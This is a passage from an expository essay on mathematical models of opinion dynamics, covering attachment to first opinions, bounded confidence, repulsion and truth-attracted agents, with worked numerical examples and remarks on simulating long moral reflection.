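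If people ignore opinions too far from their own, the result holds only in part. *Bounded Confidence under Preferential Flip* (Parravano, Andina-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez, 2016) simulated 20 agents with opinions on two issues, who ignored both distant opinions and anyone they regarded as an enemy. The agents split into clusters. After ten rounds, the opinions of the ten agents in the largest cluster lay almost exactly along a line, but each cluster's line ran in its own direction, and the clusters together did not lie on one line.

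The theorem also doesn't cover people who try to make their views fit together. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) adds links between issues, so that a person's opinion on one affects their opinion on another. Depending on the links, opinions on different issues can approach the same numerical value, move to opposite values or never settle. This gap is serious if the opinions are moral values, because much of moral reflection consists of asking what one judgment implies for another.

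### Do opinions line up in practice?

Political scientists use the term issue alignment, or constraint, for how well people's opinions on one issue predict their opinions on others. American voters are the standard example. Vaeth, in *Voter Ideology*, finds it puzzling that a voter's place on a single left-right axis predicts their positions on most policy issues, even though these range from taxation to the environment. Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes*, measure how much an opinion on one topic reveals about several others at once. They find that this alignment has risen consistently in the American National Election Studies, which are long-running voter surveys, and that party identification has become more important.

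Persuasion bias is only one possible explanation. *Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray, 2023) attributes the single dimension to candidates. In its model of elections, candidates could bundle issues in various ways, but the only stable outcome is for them to bundle logically related issues. In other models, including the one in *Ideological polarization in static networks* (2025), opinions on one topic influence opinions on another. In one such model reviewed by Starnini and colleagues, Ben's view on uniforms responds directly to Chloe's view on aid. When agents in that model mostly meet like-minded agents and the topics overlap enough, they split into two camps that disagree about both topics.

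Starnini and colleagues also describe explanations based on social ties. People may move towards those they like and away from those they dislike, whatever the issue. Or traits such as age and religion may already be correlated, and opinions then divide along the same lines. These models can produce alignment together with wide disagreement, which is hard to get from plain averaging.

In most countries, though, people's social and economic positions are barely correlated. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries. In the 96 countries where they could compare the two kinds of position, the median correlation was 0.01, and in 65 it was between −0.1 and 0.1. It was 0.54 in the United States, 0.48 in Canada and −0.16 in Hungary.

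The change of sign between countries fits the averaging model fairly well, because in that model chance determines which positions go together. The change is harder to explain if logic determines the bundles, because logic is the same in Hungary as in Canada. But the averaging model predicts a strong correlation, positive or negative, and most countries have almost none. Survey error is unlikely to be the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.74 for the two scales, and if these hold within countries, perfect alignment would still appear as a correlation of about 0.7. Perhaps new issues arrive faster than people can discuss them, or people trust different sources on different subjects.

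The United States fits the averaging model poorly for a different reason. Its voters' opinions on different issues line up along one dimension, but Vaeth cites evidence that voters are increasingly clustered around two poles, whereas averaging should bring them closer together. The growing importance of party identification suggests that parties cause much of the alignment.

Ibrahim and colleagues also compared people with more and less interest in politics. In the ten countries where social and economic positions clearly went together, the correlation was 0.12 among the least interested third and 0.28 among the most interested. In the other countries there was no correlation even among the most interested. They presumably discuss politics most, so if discussion were enough to align opinions, theirs should be aligned in far more than ten countries.

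## What happens when people stay attached to their first opinions?

Proskurnikov and Tempo recount that in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" for a model of influence to end in lasting camps instead of the usual agreement. One possible answer is that the opinions people held before the discussion keep pulling them back.

*Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) extended the averaging model to include people's attachment to their first opinions. Friedkin, a sociologist, and Johnsen, a mathematician, hoped to show that the same theory of influence could serve sociologists who studied conformity and those who studied conflict. In their model, the circumstances and other factors that shaped people's first opinions continue to influence their opinions in every later round. The original version had one level of attachment for the whole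 group, while later versions give each person their own.

### The rule and its limit

Each agent has a susceptibility, λ, between 0 and 1. In every round, the agent averages the opinions it hears, as before, and then mixes the result with its own first opinion. The average gets a share λ, and the first opinion gets the remaining 1 − λ. For the whole group,

x(t+1) = ΛT x(t) + (I − Λ) x(0),

where T is again the table of trust weights, I is the identity matrix, and Λ has the susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

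Attachment differs from self-trust, which is trust in one's own current opinion and usually only delays agreement.

Suppose Anna starts at 0 and Ben at 1, each gives half their trust to themselves and half to the other, and both have a susceptibility of 0.8. The average of their opinions is 0.5, so Anna moves to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 and Ben moves to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The average is still 0.5, so the next round changes nothing. The remaining gap of 0.2 equals one minus the susceptibility, so with full susceptibility both would have ended at 0.5. The gap also depends on the trust weights. If Anna and Ben each kept three-quarters of their trust for themselves, they would settle one-third apart.

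To find where a larger group settles, suppose it has reached a fixed point x\*. Then x\* = ΛT x\* + (I − Λ) x(0), and solving for x\* gives

x\* = (I − ΛT)^(−1) (I − Λ) x(0).

Each round multiplies the group's distance from x\* by ΛT. If nobody's susceptibility is above 0.8, the largest distance shrinks by at least a fifth every time, so the opinions approach x\*. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* shows that the formula holds exactly when every agent either has some attachment or can reach, through a chain of trust, someone who does. Two people with no attachment who listen only to each other break this condition. They follow plain averaging, so they may still converge, but I − ΛT has no inverse.

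The random walk from the discussion of averaging helps explain why the group rarely agrees. A token again moves from person to person according to their trust weights, but now each holder keeps it for good with probability 1 − λ. An agent's final opinion is the average of everyone's first opinions, weighted by the chance that a token starting with that agent stops with each person. If the token starts with Anna, it stops at once with probability 0.2, and otherwise it is equally likely to stop with her or with Ben. Her final opinion is therefore 60% her own first opinion and 40% his. Because the token may stop before it has gone far, where it starts now affects where it stops.

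So opinions settle, generally at different points, and first opinions always affect where they settle. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, find one exception. When only some people are attached to their first opinions, only those people's first opinions affect the outcome, because no token ever stops with anyone else.

Even slight attachment to first opinions can preserve a lot of disagreement if a group is poorly connected. Consider a pattern of disagreement that would keep a share μ of its size each round under plain averaging. If everyone has susceptibility λ, it settles at (1 − λ)/(1 − λμ) of its original size. For the two camps that give each other 1% of their trust, μ is 0.98. They permanently keep about a third of their original gap if their susceptibility is 0.99, and 93% of it if their susceptibility is 0.8.

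Attachment also weakens the tendency of opinions on different issues to line up. With a susceptibility of 0.8, the friends who disagreed about foreign aid and school uniforms would settle with Ben still the keenest on aid and the most opposed to uniforms. The correlation between the two issues would go from −0.65 to −0.37, instead of approaching 1. So attachment can explain why disagreements stay large, but makes it harder to explain why they would fall along a single dimension.

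### One person who never moves

A person with a susceptibility of 0 never changes their opinion. Anna was like this when she listened to nobody and drew Ben and Chloe all the way to her view. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that one such person also draws everyone else all the way in a version of plain averaging where each opinion is a random yes or no. If the others are attached to their own first opinions, they move only part of the way. The table shows what happens to Anna and Ben at different susceptibilities, first when both have the same susceptibility and then when Anna refuses to move from 0.

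| Susceptibility | Both susceptible: Anna, Ben | Anna never moves: Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.495, 0.505 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.67 |

Eger (2013), in *Opinion dynamics under opposition*, objects that total stubbornness is unrealistic, since hardly anyone is completely immune to other people's influence. That seems right for individuals, but less so for a political party or a propaganda outlet, which may broadcast its views without listening to anyone. A model of partial attachment avoids most of this objection, but it still assumes that the influence of a first opinion never fades. After fifty years, Anna may not even remember what she first thought.

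### What compromise costs

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, read the same model as a game in which people dislike both disagreeing with others and departing from their own first view. Agent i's cost is

(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²,

where s is a first opinion, z is a current one, and wᵢⱼ measures how much i minds disagreeing with j. The opinion that minimises this cost is a weighted average of i's first opinion and the others' current ones. An agent who follows the update rule is therefore always choosing the most comfortable opinion available, given what the others think at the moment. With a susceptibility of 0.8, Anna and Ben behave as if they minded disagreeing with each other twice as much as departing from their first views.

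The group could be more comfortable overall. When Anna moves towards Ben, she makes him more comfortable too, but she doesn't take this into account, so she stops too early. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe start at 0, 1/2 and 1, all the weights are 1, and Anna and Chloe each talk only to Ben. They settle at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, with a total discomfort of 3/8. If Anna and Chloe had moved further, to 1/3 and 2/3, the total would have been 1/3.

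The first total is 9/8 of the second, and Bindel and colleagues prove that no group does worse if every tie is equally strong in both directions. The proof splits the first opinions into separate patterns, much as in the analysis of averaging. For each pattern, the total where people settle is (m+4)(m+1)/(m+2)² times the lowest possible total. Here m is the part of the total that comes from disagreeing with others if everyone voices the pattern unchanged, divided by the sum of the pattern's squared entries. This ratio peaks at 9/8 when m is 2, as it is for Anna and Chloe on opposite sides of Ben.

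There is no such limit when influence runs one way. Suppose 100 people start at 0 and all follow a celebrity who starts at 1 and listens to nobody. Each follower settles at 1/2 and has a cost of 1/2, so the total cost is 50. If the celebrity moved to 0, the total would be 1. If the celebrity listened to one follower, the celebrity would settle at 2/3 and the followers at 1/3, which would cut the total to about 22.

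These costs measure discomfort, so a low total doesn't mean that a group is closer to the truth, or even that people have changed their minds. Bindel and colleagues distinguish a person's intrinsic belief, which stays fixed, from their overall opinion, which is a compromise between that belief and other people's opinions. On this reading, Anna and Ben end up 0.2 apart in what they say but are still a full point apart in what they believe. Anyone extrapolating their values would have to decide whether to use their intrinsic beliefs or their overall opinions.

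### When one belief depends on another

Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, link each agent's beliefs on different issues with a matrix of logical dependence, C. Each row of C gives the shares that several beliefs have in determining one belief. Agents first average what they hear on every issue, then use C to combine these averages across issues, and finally mix in their first opinions:

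X(t+1) = ΛT X(t) Cᵀ + (I − Λ) X(0),

where X has a row for each agent and a column for each issue.

*Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* shows how a link between two issues can change people's final opinions. Its example uses opinions about fish and salmon, with trust weights from an experiment with four people. One person never moves from 75 on fish and −50 on salmon, where positive numbers mean liking and negative numbers mean disliking. Another starts at 25 on both. If the issues are separate, the second person ends at 60 on fish and −19 on salmon. If opinions of salmon depend 30% on opinions of fish, and opinions of fish depend 20% on opinions of salmon, the second person ends at 39 on fish and 12 on salmon.

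Friedkin and colleagues' main case is American opinion on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In their account, the speech linked three statements: that the weapons existed, that they were a real and present danger, and that a preemptive invasion would be a just war. Anyone who accepted the first had reason to accept the other two.

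In their simulation, people start nearly certain of the first statement, unsure of the second and nearly certain that the third is false. If everyone is fully susceptible and the beliefs are separate, the group reaches consensus on roughly those views. If the first belief determines the other two, the group agrees that all three statements are true. With some attachment, differences between people remain in both cases. If everyone starts at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the first belief determines the others, full susceptibility leads to 0.9 on all three, while a susceptibility of 0.8 leads to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.74.

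When the first belief collapses, the same links weaken the beliefs that depend on it. Polls found strong majority support for the invasion just after it happened, but after nobody found any weapons, a strong majority thought the war had rested on incorrect assumptions. This fits the model, but Friedkin and colleagues chose the links and starting beliefs to illustrate it and did not estimate them from the polls. Their simulated public also starts out far more opposed to war than the real one, which had slightly favoured an invasion for a decade.

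Links matter for values because they can move opinions on an issue outside the range where they started. Everyone in the example began at 0.1 on the justice of the war and ended at 0.74 or higher, which averaging alone could not have produced. Similarly, a society that approves of slavery could come to reject it if its members already held a principle that condemns it and began to draw that conclusion. But links can spread mistakes just as easily, as the Iraq case shows.

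Links between statements can also make followers disagree with their leaders. Suppose a few people never move from opinions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three statements because they see no link between them, while everyone else is fully susceptible to influence and does see a link. The others end at 0.9 on all three statements, so they endorse a war that the people they followed think is unjust.

### Is attachment a bias?

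On questions of fact, staying attached to a first opinion seems to be a mistake. If Anna's and Ben's first estimates are equally reliable, both should end at the midpoint, and Anna has no reason to lean towards her own. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) explains attachment as the continuing effect of outside factors that influenced the group in the past. For a moral view, these might include propaganda or an upbringing that the person would reject on reflection. In a related model from *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity* (Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn, 2016), rigid beliefs protect cults from mainstream views, and a few zealots can overturn a society's consensus.

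The case for attachment is stronger when the opinions are values. Chloe may give away 30% of her income because she promised to years ago and has built her life around it. Learning that her friends would give less doesn't show that she made a mistake. If she moved towards the views of everyone she talked to, her values would soon depend mostly on who those people were.

Attachment can also protect a group from its most influential member. In another of Friedkin and colleagues' examples, six policy-makers discuss Iraq, and all initially think that an invasion would be unjust. Three of them think that weapons of mass destruction would justify an invasion and three don't, but the others place most of their trust in one of the first three. All six are fully susceptible to influence, meaning that they have no attachment to their first opinions, and they quickly agree that the invasion would be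 just. Nobody has given the three dissenters a reason to think that weapons would justify it. Friedkin and colleagues present this as an example of groupthink.

The model can't separate good attachment from bad, because susceptibility is the same whatever people hear. A reasonable person's attachment would weaken on learning that a first view rested on a false belief, but not just because a friend kept repeating the opposite. (Some accounts of reflection likewise ask people to stay faithful to their initial commitments without making those commitments immune to revision.)

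Anyone using this model to simulate people's reflection would therefore have to choose how susceptible each person is, and that choice largely determines how much they end up agreeing. Making everyone fully susceptible would produce agreement in any well-connected group, but some people would reject that change, and may regard steadfastness as a virtue. If only the willing were made fully susceptible, the views of the steadfast would determine where the willing ended up. If a single zealot refused to move, everyone else could end up adopting the zealot's values.

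## When does a group split into lasting camps?

Attachment to first opinions can keep people apart, but it doesn't explain why they often gather into a few camps whose members agree with each other. Camps do form if people ignore any opinion too far from their own, an assumption modellers call bounded confidence.

### Two models of selective listening

In these models, each agent has a confidence bound, which is the largest difference of opinion at which it still listens to someone. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, studied a version in which everyone updates at once. In every round, each agent moves to the plain average of all the opinions within its bound, including its own. If the bound is ε, then

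xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over all agents j with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε.

This is still averaging, but the trust weights now depend on the opinions. As a person's opinion changes, some opinions become close enough to influence it and others become too distant to do so.

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step. If their opinions are within the bound, both move to the midpoint or a fixed fraction of the way there. Otherwise, neither changes. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) surveys both models.

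When everyone has the same bound, the Hegselmann–Krause model always stops after finitely many rounds, and the final camps are further apart than the bound. *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (Song, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) restates both results. The second can be proved by starting with the lowest camp once opinions have stopped changing. If its members were within the bound of anyone else, those other opinions would all be higher, so the members would still be moving up. They must therefore be further than the bound from everyone else, and the same argument then applies to the next camp.

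Opinions in this model eventually stop changing, while under plain averaging they usually only approach a limit. When people are all within the bound of each other and of nobody else, they hear the same opinions, calculate the same average and agree in one round. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2019), in *On the Convergence Properties of Social Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics*, report that the slowest groups of n people take between the order of n² and n³ rounds to stop. They also prove that if some pairs can never meet and starting opinions are random, the expected number of rounds is infinite. Such a group may come close enough that everyone is within everyone else's bound, after which it follows plain averaging.

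The Deffuant–Weisbuch model with a common bound also converges to camps that are further apart than the bound, though usually not in finite time.

### Five people on a line

Suppose five people start at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with a bound of 0.25.

| Round | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1 |
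| 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.292 | 0.500 | 0.708 | 0.813 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.326 | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.355 | 0.500 | 0.645 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the first four rounds, the first person hears only the second, who keeps moving up because they also hear the third. After round 4, the first person is close enough to hear the third directly. After round 5, the two sides are 0.241 apart, just within the bound, and in round 6 everyone agrees.

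With a bound of 0.24, nobody hears anybody and nobody ever moves.

Whether the extremes ever meet depends on the people in between. Without the third person, the other four form two pairs after one round, at 0.125 and 0.875, and stay there. If the second and fourth are missing instead, nobody moves.

However, a group can still split when an unbroken chain of intermediate positions connects its extremes. If one more person joins at each end, making two at 0 and two at 1, the second person's average falls to 0.188 in the first round. That is too far from the third person, who stays alone at 0.5 while the others settle at 0.118 and 0.882. The added people pull the intermediaries away from the middle even though they bring no new opinions.

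In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model with a bound of 0.25, the original five can never all agree. Whichever neighbours meet first, at least one of them moves away from the neighbour on their other side. The gap between those two then exceeds the bound and can never close.

The order of meetings can also determine whether a group splits. Suppose Anna is at 0, Ben at 0.2 and Chloe at 0.34, again with a bound of 0.25. If Anna and Ben meet first, both move to 0.1, which is still within 0.25 of Chloe, and the three will eventually agree. If Ben and Chloe meet first, both move to 0.27, which is too far from Anna for either of them to influence her again. Lorenz's survey reports that someone who controls who meets whom, and when, can bring about consensus or prevent it for a wide range of bounds. This is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a long moral conversation and act on its result, because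 the schedule might determine the result.

The table also shows how far a series of small steps can take someone. The first person starts at 0 and ends at 0.5, an opinion they would have ignored in round 0. Whether that should reassure us depends on why they took each step. Someone may come to accept a demanding moral view because each stage gave them a good reason to move to the next. But in this model people move only because those near them have moved, which would lead them to a bad view just as easily.

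### How many camps form in a large group?

Lorenz summarises simulations of large populations with bifurcation diagrams. The horizontal axis shows the confidence bound, and the lines above each bound show the camps' final opinions when opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1. A line splits in two at the bound below which one camp becomes two.

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch diagram, everyone ends in one central camp if the bound is at least 0.5. As the bound shrinks, small groups first stay near 0 and 1, outside the central camp. The central camp then splits in two at about 0.27, and at smaller bounds a new camp appears between the two halves. This sequence seems to repeat as the bound shrinks further. The number of large camps is roughly 1/(2 × bound), rounded down, so a bound of 0.1 gives about five. This makes sense if each camp forms from people within about one bound on either side.

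Consensus is easier in the Hegselmann–Krause model, where it needs a bound of only about 0.19, though another calculation put the threshold at about 0.22. Lorenz suggests that the difference may come from treating time as continuous, or from dividing the scale into 1,000 positions instead of 1,001. People in the middle share one position when the number is odd and have to move together, but an even number spreads them over two positions, and the group can split between them.

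The five people in the table needed a bound of 0.25 to reach consensus. The threshold is lower for a large population because there are people to fill the gaps between opinions, but they also have to be able to reach each other. Lorenz cites evidence that the threshold rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 if people can hear only their contacts in a social network and the number of contacts doesn't grow with the population.

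If people listen only to those whose overall position is close to theirs, adding more independent issues to a discussion makes consensus harder, because two people have more ways to be far apart. But when the opinions are shares of a fixed budget, adding more items makes consensus easier, up to a point. So a group may find it easier to agree on how to divide a fixed sum among ten causes than on ten unrelated moral questions.

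The distance between camps is harder to determine than their number. A 2007 conjecture says that in a dense crowd, neighbouring Hegselmann–Krause camps end up about twice the bound apart. *The 2R-Conjecture for the Hegselmann–Krause Model* (Dey, Etesami and Gopalan, 2025) offers a proof that the average gap approaches this distance as an infinite line of randomly placed agents gets denser. In its formula, the final average gap always equals twice the bound plus the average starting distance between neighbours. This can't be right at every density, because if all neighbours start further apart than the bound, nobody moves and the average gap doesn't change. The paper's simulations support the conjecture for dense crowds, but the proof seems to need repair. A stronger version, in which every gap approaches twice the bound, remains open in the paper.

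### More open minds, less agreement

People who listen to a wider range of opinions can sometimes find it harder to agree. In *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, Lorenz (2006) lowered the bound on how far apart two people's opinions can be before they ignore each other. Consensus gave way to two camps, but returned over a range of still lower bounds. In his diagrams, a tiny group remains between the two camps, and when consensus returns, it takes a very long time to form.

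Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 analysis suggested that the model's behaviour changed smoothly with the bound. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) describes the changes as wild and chaotic, and says that he and Krause completely overlooked this. In his most dramatic example, a consensus breaks down when the bound gets larger.

A group of seven is enough to produce the effect. Suppose four people would give away none of their income, Ben would give 7%, Chloe 21% and Dan 41%.

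| Bound | After one round: the four, Ben, Chloe, Dan | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1.4, 4.7, 23, 31 | Everyone agrees on 8.5% |
| 21 points | 4.7, 4.7, 9.9, 31 | Six people at 5.5%, Dan at 31% |
| 22 points | 4.7, 4.7, 9.9, 31 | Everyone agrees on 8.2% |

With a bound of 20, Chloe doesn't hear the four who would give nothing. She stays close enough to Dan to pull him down while Ben pulls the four up. With a bound of 21, she hears all four at once and drops to 9.9%, which leaves Dan, at 31%, just outside the bound. With a bound of 22, she drops just as far, but Dan can still hear her.

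So an intermediary who becomes more open-minded can be worse at mediating. If Chloe listens to everyone on one side before she has brought the other side closer, she may end up joining the larger side.

For a given set of starting opinions, the way opinions change differs only at finitely many values of the bound. Molignini (2025) proved this and two other conjectures of Hegselmann's in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*. For the five people in the earlier table, every bound from 0.25 to just under 0.2604 produces exactly the same six rounds. At 0.2604, the first and third people hear each other one round sooner. Hegselmann's method lists all the values at which such changes occur and checks them one at a time.

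His method needs exact fractions, because even a tiny rounding error can change who hears whom. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.2 comes out slightly below 0.1, and 0.4 − 0.3 slightly above it. With a bound of 0.1, someone at 0.3 would hear a person at 0.2 but not one at 0.4. *A rigorous formulation of and partial results on Lorenz's "consensus strikes back"* (Wedin, 2021) proves part of the effect that Lorenz saw, so the effect is not just a product of rounding.

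### Can chance bring camps back together?

People sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Modellers represent this as noise, meaning random changes of opinion, and even a little noise can undo a split.

Suppose two camps of five people have settled at 0.35 and 0.65, with a bound of 0.25. They are 0.3 apart, so neither hears the other. Then one person from the lower camp reads a novel and moves to 0.5, where everyone can hear them. In the next round, the rest of the lower camp moves up to 0.38 and the upper camp moves down to 0.625. The camps are now 0.245 apart, close enough to hear each other, and one round later all ten people agree.

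A united group is less likely to split. If one member moves a little, the others draw that person back, and only a jump larger than the bound can cut someone off from the group. Small random changes should therefore merge camps more often than they split them, provided the gap is small enough for someone to land within reach of both sides.

Lasting camps also depend on people completely ignoring distant opinions. Lorenz mentions versions in which influence fades gradually with distance, and reports quite similar results. But if everyone always gives everyone else at least a small fixed share of trust, the proof of consensus for plain averaging applies, and any camps must eventually merge. Simulated camps can look permanent just because the simulation stopped too soon.

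Whether people give their opponents' views no weight or 0.1% matters more for extrapolated reflection than for politics. It makes little difference in an election campaign, which ends after a few months, but over thousands of years of reflection it could decide whether moral camps last. Rare events, such as a person changing sides, also matter more, because they become nearly certain if the reflection goes on long enough.

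### People with different bounds

A group in which some people are more open-minded than others can reach consensus even when most or all of its members have bounds below the usual threshold of 0.27. Lorenz describes a Deffuant–Weisbuch simulation of 192 people with a bound of 0.2 and eight with a bound of 0.4. Two big camps formed at first, as they would have without the eight, but eventually everyone agreed. Consensus is also possible in groups that mix bounds of 0.11 and 0.22.

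The agreement may be far from the group's initial average, though. When two people's opinions are too far apart for the closed-minded person to be influenced but close enough for the open-minded one, only the open-minded person moves. Groups of open-minded people therefore tend to drift towards groups of closed-minded ones. If a few closed-minded people start at the extremes, the open-minded majority may split between the two extremes or drift together to one of them.

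Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Properties of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model*, proved that opinions converge with probability 1 even when people differ in their bounds, meaning how distant an opinion they will listen to. The proof assumes that people who listen move at least halfway toward the other person's opinion. Any two people end up either agreeing or further apart than the larger of their two bounds. One person who listens to the whole scale therefore guarantees consensus, because nobody can be further from that person than their bound. The proof doesn't cover people who move less than halfway.

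Mirtabatabaei and Bullo conjectured in 2012 that opinions in the Hegselmann–Krause model always converge, even when people's bounds differ. Etesami and Touri refuted this in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (2026) with a six-person counterexample. Two people sit at 0 and 1 with bounds so small that they never move. Ben starts at about 0.139 with a bound of 0.25, and Chloe starts at 0.4 with a bound of 0.59. The other two mirror Ben and Chloe on the upper half of the scale.

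| Round | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.251 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.400 |

At first, Ben hears only himself and the person at 0, so he halves his distance from 0 every round. His mirror image moves towards 1 in the same way and, after round 4, is too far away for Chloe to hear. Chloe then drops to about 0.25, where Ben can hear her, and she pulls him back up. As he rises, his mirror image comes down, until Chloe can hear both of them again after round 9. She returns to 0.4, where Ben can't hear her, and the cycle starts again.

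All six members of this group repeatedly average the opinions they take seriously, using fixed standards for which opinions those are. Four of them never stop changing their minds, even though nobody in the group is contrary or forgetful.

Opinions can also converge even when people never settle on whom to listen to. *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, 2026) gives an example with seven people, in which the middle one listens to two neighbours in every second round, forever.

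A related model gives people different ranges of influence instead of different degrees of openness, so some can persuade listeners whose opinions are further from their own. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin's follow-up, *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (2026), presents a group of 53 people whose opinions settle into a cycle that repeats every 55 rounds. An AI model found this example. Slightly changing everyone's starting opinion and range doesn't stop the cycling, so cycling should have a positive probability when starting opinions are random. It isn't known how large that probability is, or whether opinions can keep changing forever without repeating.

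### When people move away from each other

A distant opinion has no effect under bounded confidence, but in models with distancing, or repulsion, people move away from it. One Deffuant–Weisbuch variant in Lorenz's survey takes this idea from social judgment theory, a psychological account of how people react to views near to and far from their own.

Suppose two camps have settled at 0.25 and 0.75 with a bound of 0.25. Now add a rule that when two people more than 0.4 apart meet, each moves 0.1 further away, stopping at the ends of the scale. If a person from the lower camp meets one from the upper camp three times, they end up at 0 and 1. If the scale had no ends, they would keep moving apart with each meeting.

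The two kinds of model predict different patterns of disagreement. Starnini and colleagues classify bounded confidence as an explanation of fragmentation, in which a population breaks into several groups, and distancing as an explanation of polarization. Bounded confidence can produce two, five or ten camps, all within the range of the starting opinions. Distancing tends to push people to the ends of the scale, including positions that nobody held at the start. In the variant that Lorenz describes, some people get stuck at the extremes, while those in the centre form the usual camps.

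The models also differ on what happens when two distant camps start talking. Plain averaging brings the camps together, bounded confidence leaves them where they are, and distancing drives them further apart. Outcomes are harder to predict when a model combines these mechanisms. *Job Done?* (Liu, Mäs and colleagues, 2023) examines very simple groups in which people are attracted to some opinions and repelled by others, and finds that intuition predicts outcomes poorly even there.

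Distancing weakens the case for trusting the values that a long discussion produces. A person might end up with an extreme moral view because their opponents irritated them, without having learned anything that supports it. The same person could have ended up in the middle if the people around them had held opinions slightly closer to their own.

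## Does a truth that attracts people bring them to agree on it?

In the models so far, agents respond only to opinions and to the links between them, so a group that starts out wrong has little chance of correcting itself. In *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, Hegselmann and Krause (2006) added a true value that attracts some or all of the agents, to study how a group fares when only some members investigate a question but everyone talks about it.

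In their model, each agent moves to a mixture of the truth and the opinions it hears:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢT + (1 − aᵢ) × the average of all opinions within i's confidence bound.

T is the truth, and aᵢ is the strength of its pull on agent i. Agents with aᵢ above zero are truth-attracted, and the rest follow the ordinary bounded-confidence rule. No agent knows what T is. The pull stands for anything that tends to move opinions toward the truth, such as an experiment or a good argument.

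Suppose Anna thinks about a question alone, with a pull of 0.1. Her distance from the truth shrinks by a tenth every round and falls below 10% of its starting value after 22 rounds.

### When everyone feels the pull

Hegselmann and Krause prove in their Funnel theorem that if the truth attracts every agent, however slightly, the group reaches consensus on the truth under rather weak conditions on how the agents influence each other.

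To see how the proof works, suppose everyone's pull is at least 0.1 and the most mistaken person is 50 points from the truth. Any average of the group's opinions is then also within 50 points of the truth. Each person ends the round at least a tenth closer to the truth than the average they heard, so everyone is within 45 points after one round and within 40.5 after two. The largest error keeps shrinking by at least a tenth each round, so everyone's opinion converges on the truth.

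This argument works for any confidence bounds and trust weights, even if some people never listen to anyone. Camps can form early on but can't last. The outcome also doesn't depend on people's starting opinions, which is rare among these models. A tiny pull toward the truth is enough, but the result depends on that pull acting on everybody, in every round, in the same direction.

### When only some people feel it

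According to the Leading-the-pack theorem, a single truth-attracted agent can lead the whole group to the truth under certain conditions, including that the others keep listening to it, directly or through intermediaries. After enough rounds, every opinion contains some share of the truth that reached it through that agent. Each time that many rounds pass, everyone's distance from the truth shrinks by at least a fixed fraction.

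Reaching the truth can be slow, though. If Anna and nine others all hear each other equally and only she is drawn to the truth, the truth contributes just 1% to the group's average each round. The group needs about 230 rounds to cut its distance from the truth to a tenth of what it was, while Anna alone would need 22.

*Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) later showed in general that an agent that doesn't start at the truth reaches it only if it keeps interacting with a truth-attracted agent. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, agents often lose this contact. *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) reports that when only part of a group is truth-attracted, usually those agents and some of their neighbours approach the truth and the others never reach it.

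A stronger pull toward the truth can make this worse. Suppose Anna and Ben both think well-off people should give away 10% of their income, but the right answer is 60%. Each ignores opinions more than 10 points from their own, and only Anna is pulled toward the right answer.

- With a pull of 0.1, Anna moves to 15% and Ben stays at 10%. He can still hear her, so he follows her, and both end at 60%.
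- With a pull of 0.3, Anna moves to 25% in the first round. Ben can't hear her any more and stays at 10% forever.

The gap that opens between Anna and Ben is the strength of the pull multiplied by their distance from the truth. So Ben is most likely to lose touch with Anna when she learns fast and the truth is far from current opinion. If moral truth is very different from what people now believe, the best moral thinkers may soon sound too strange for others to take seriously.

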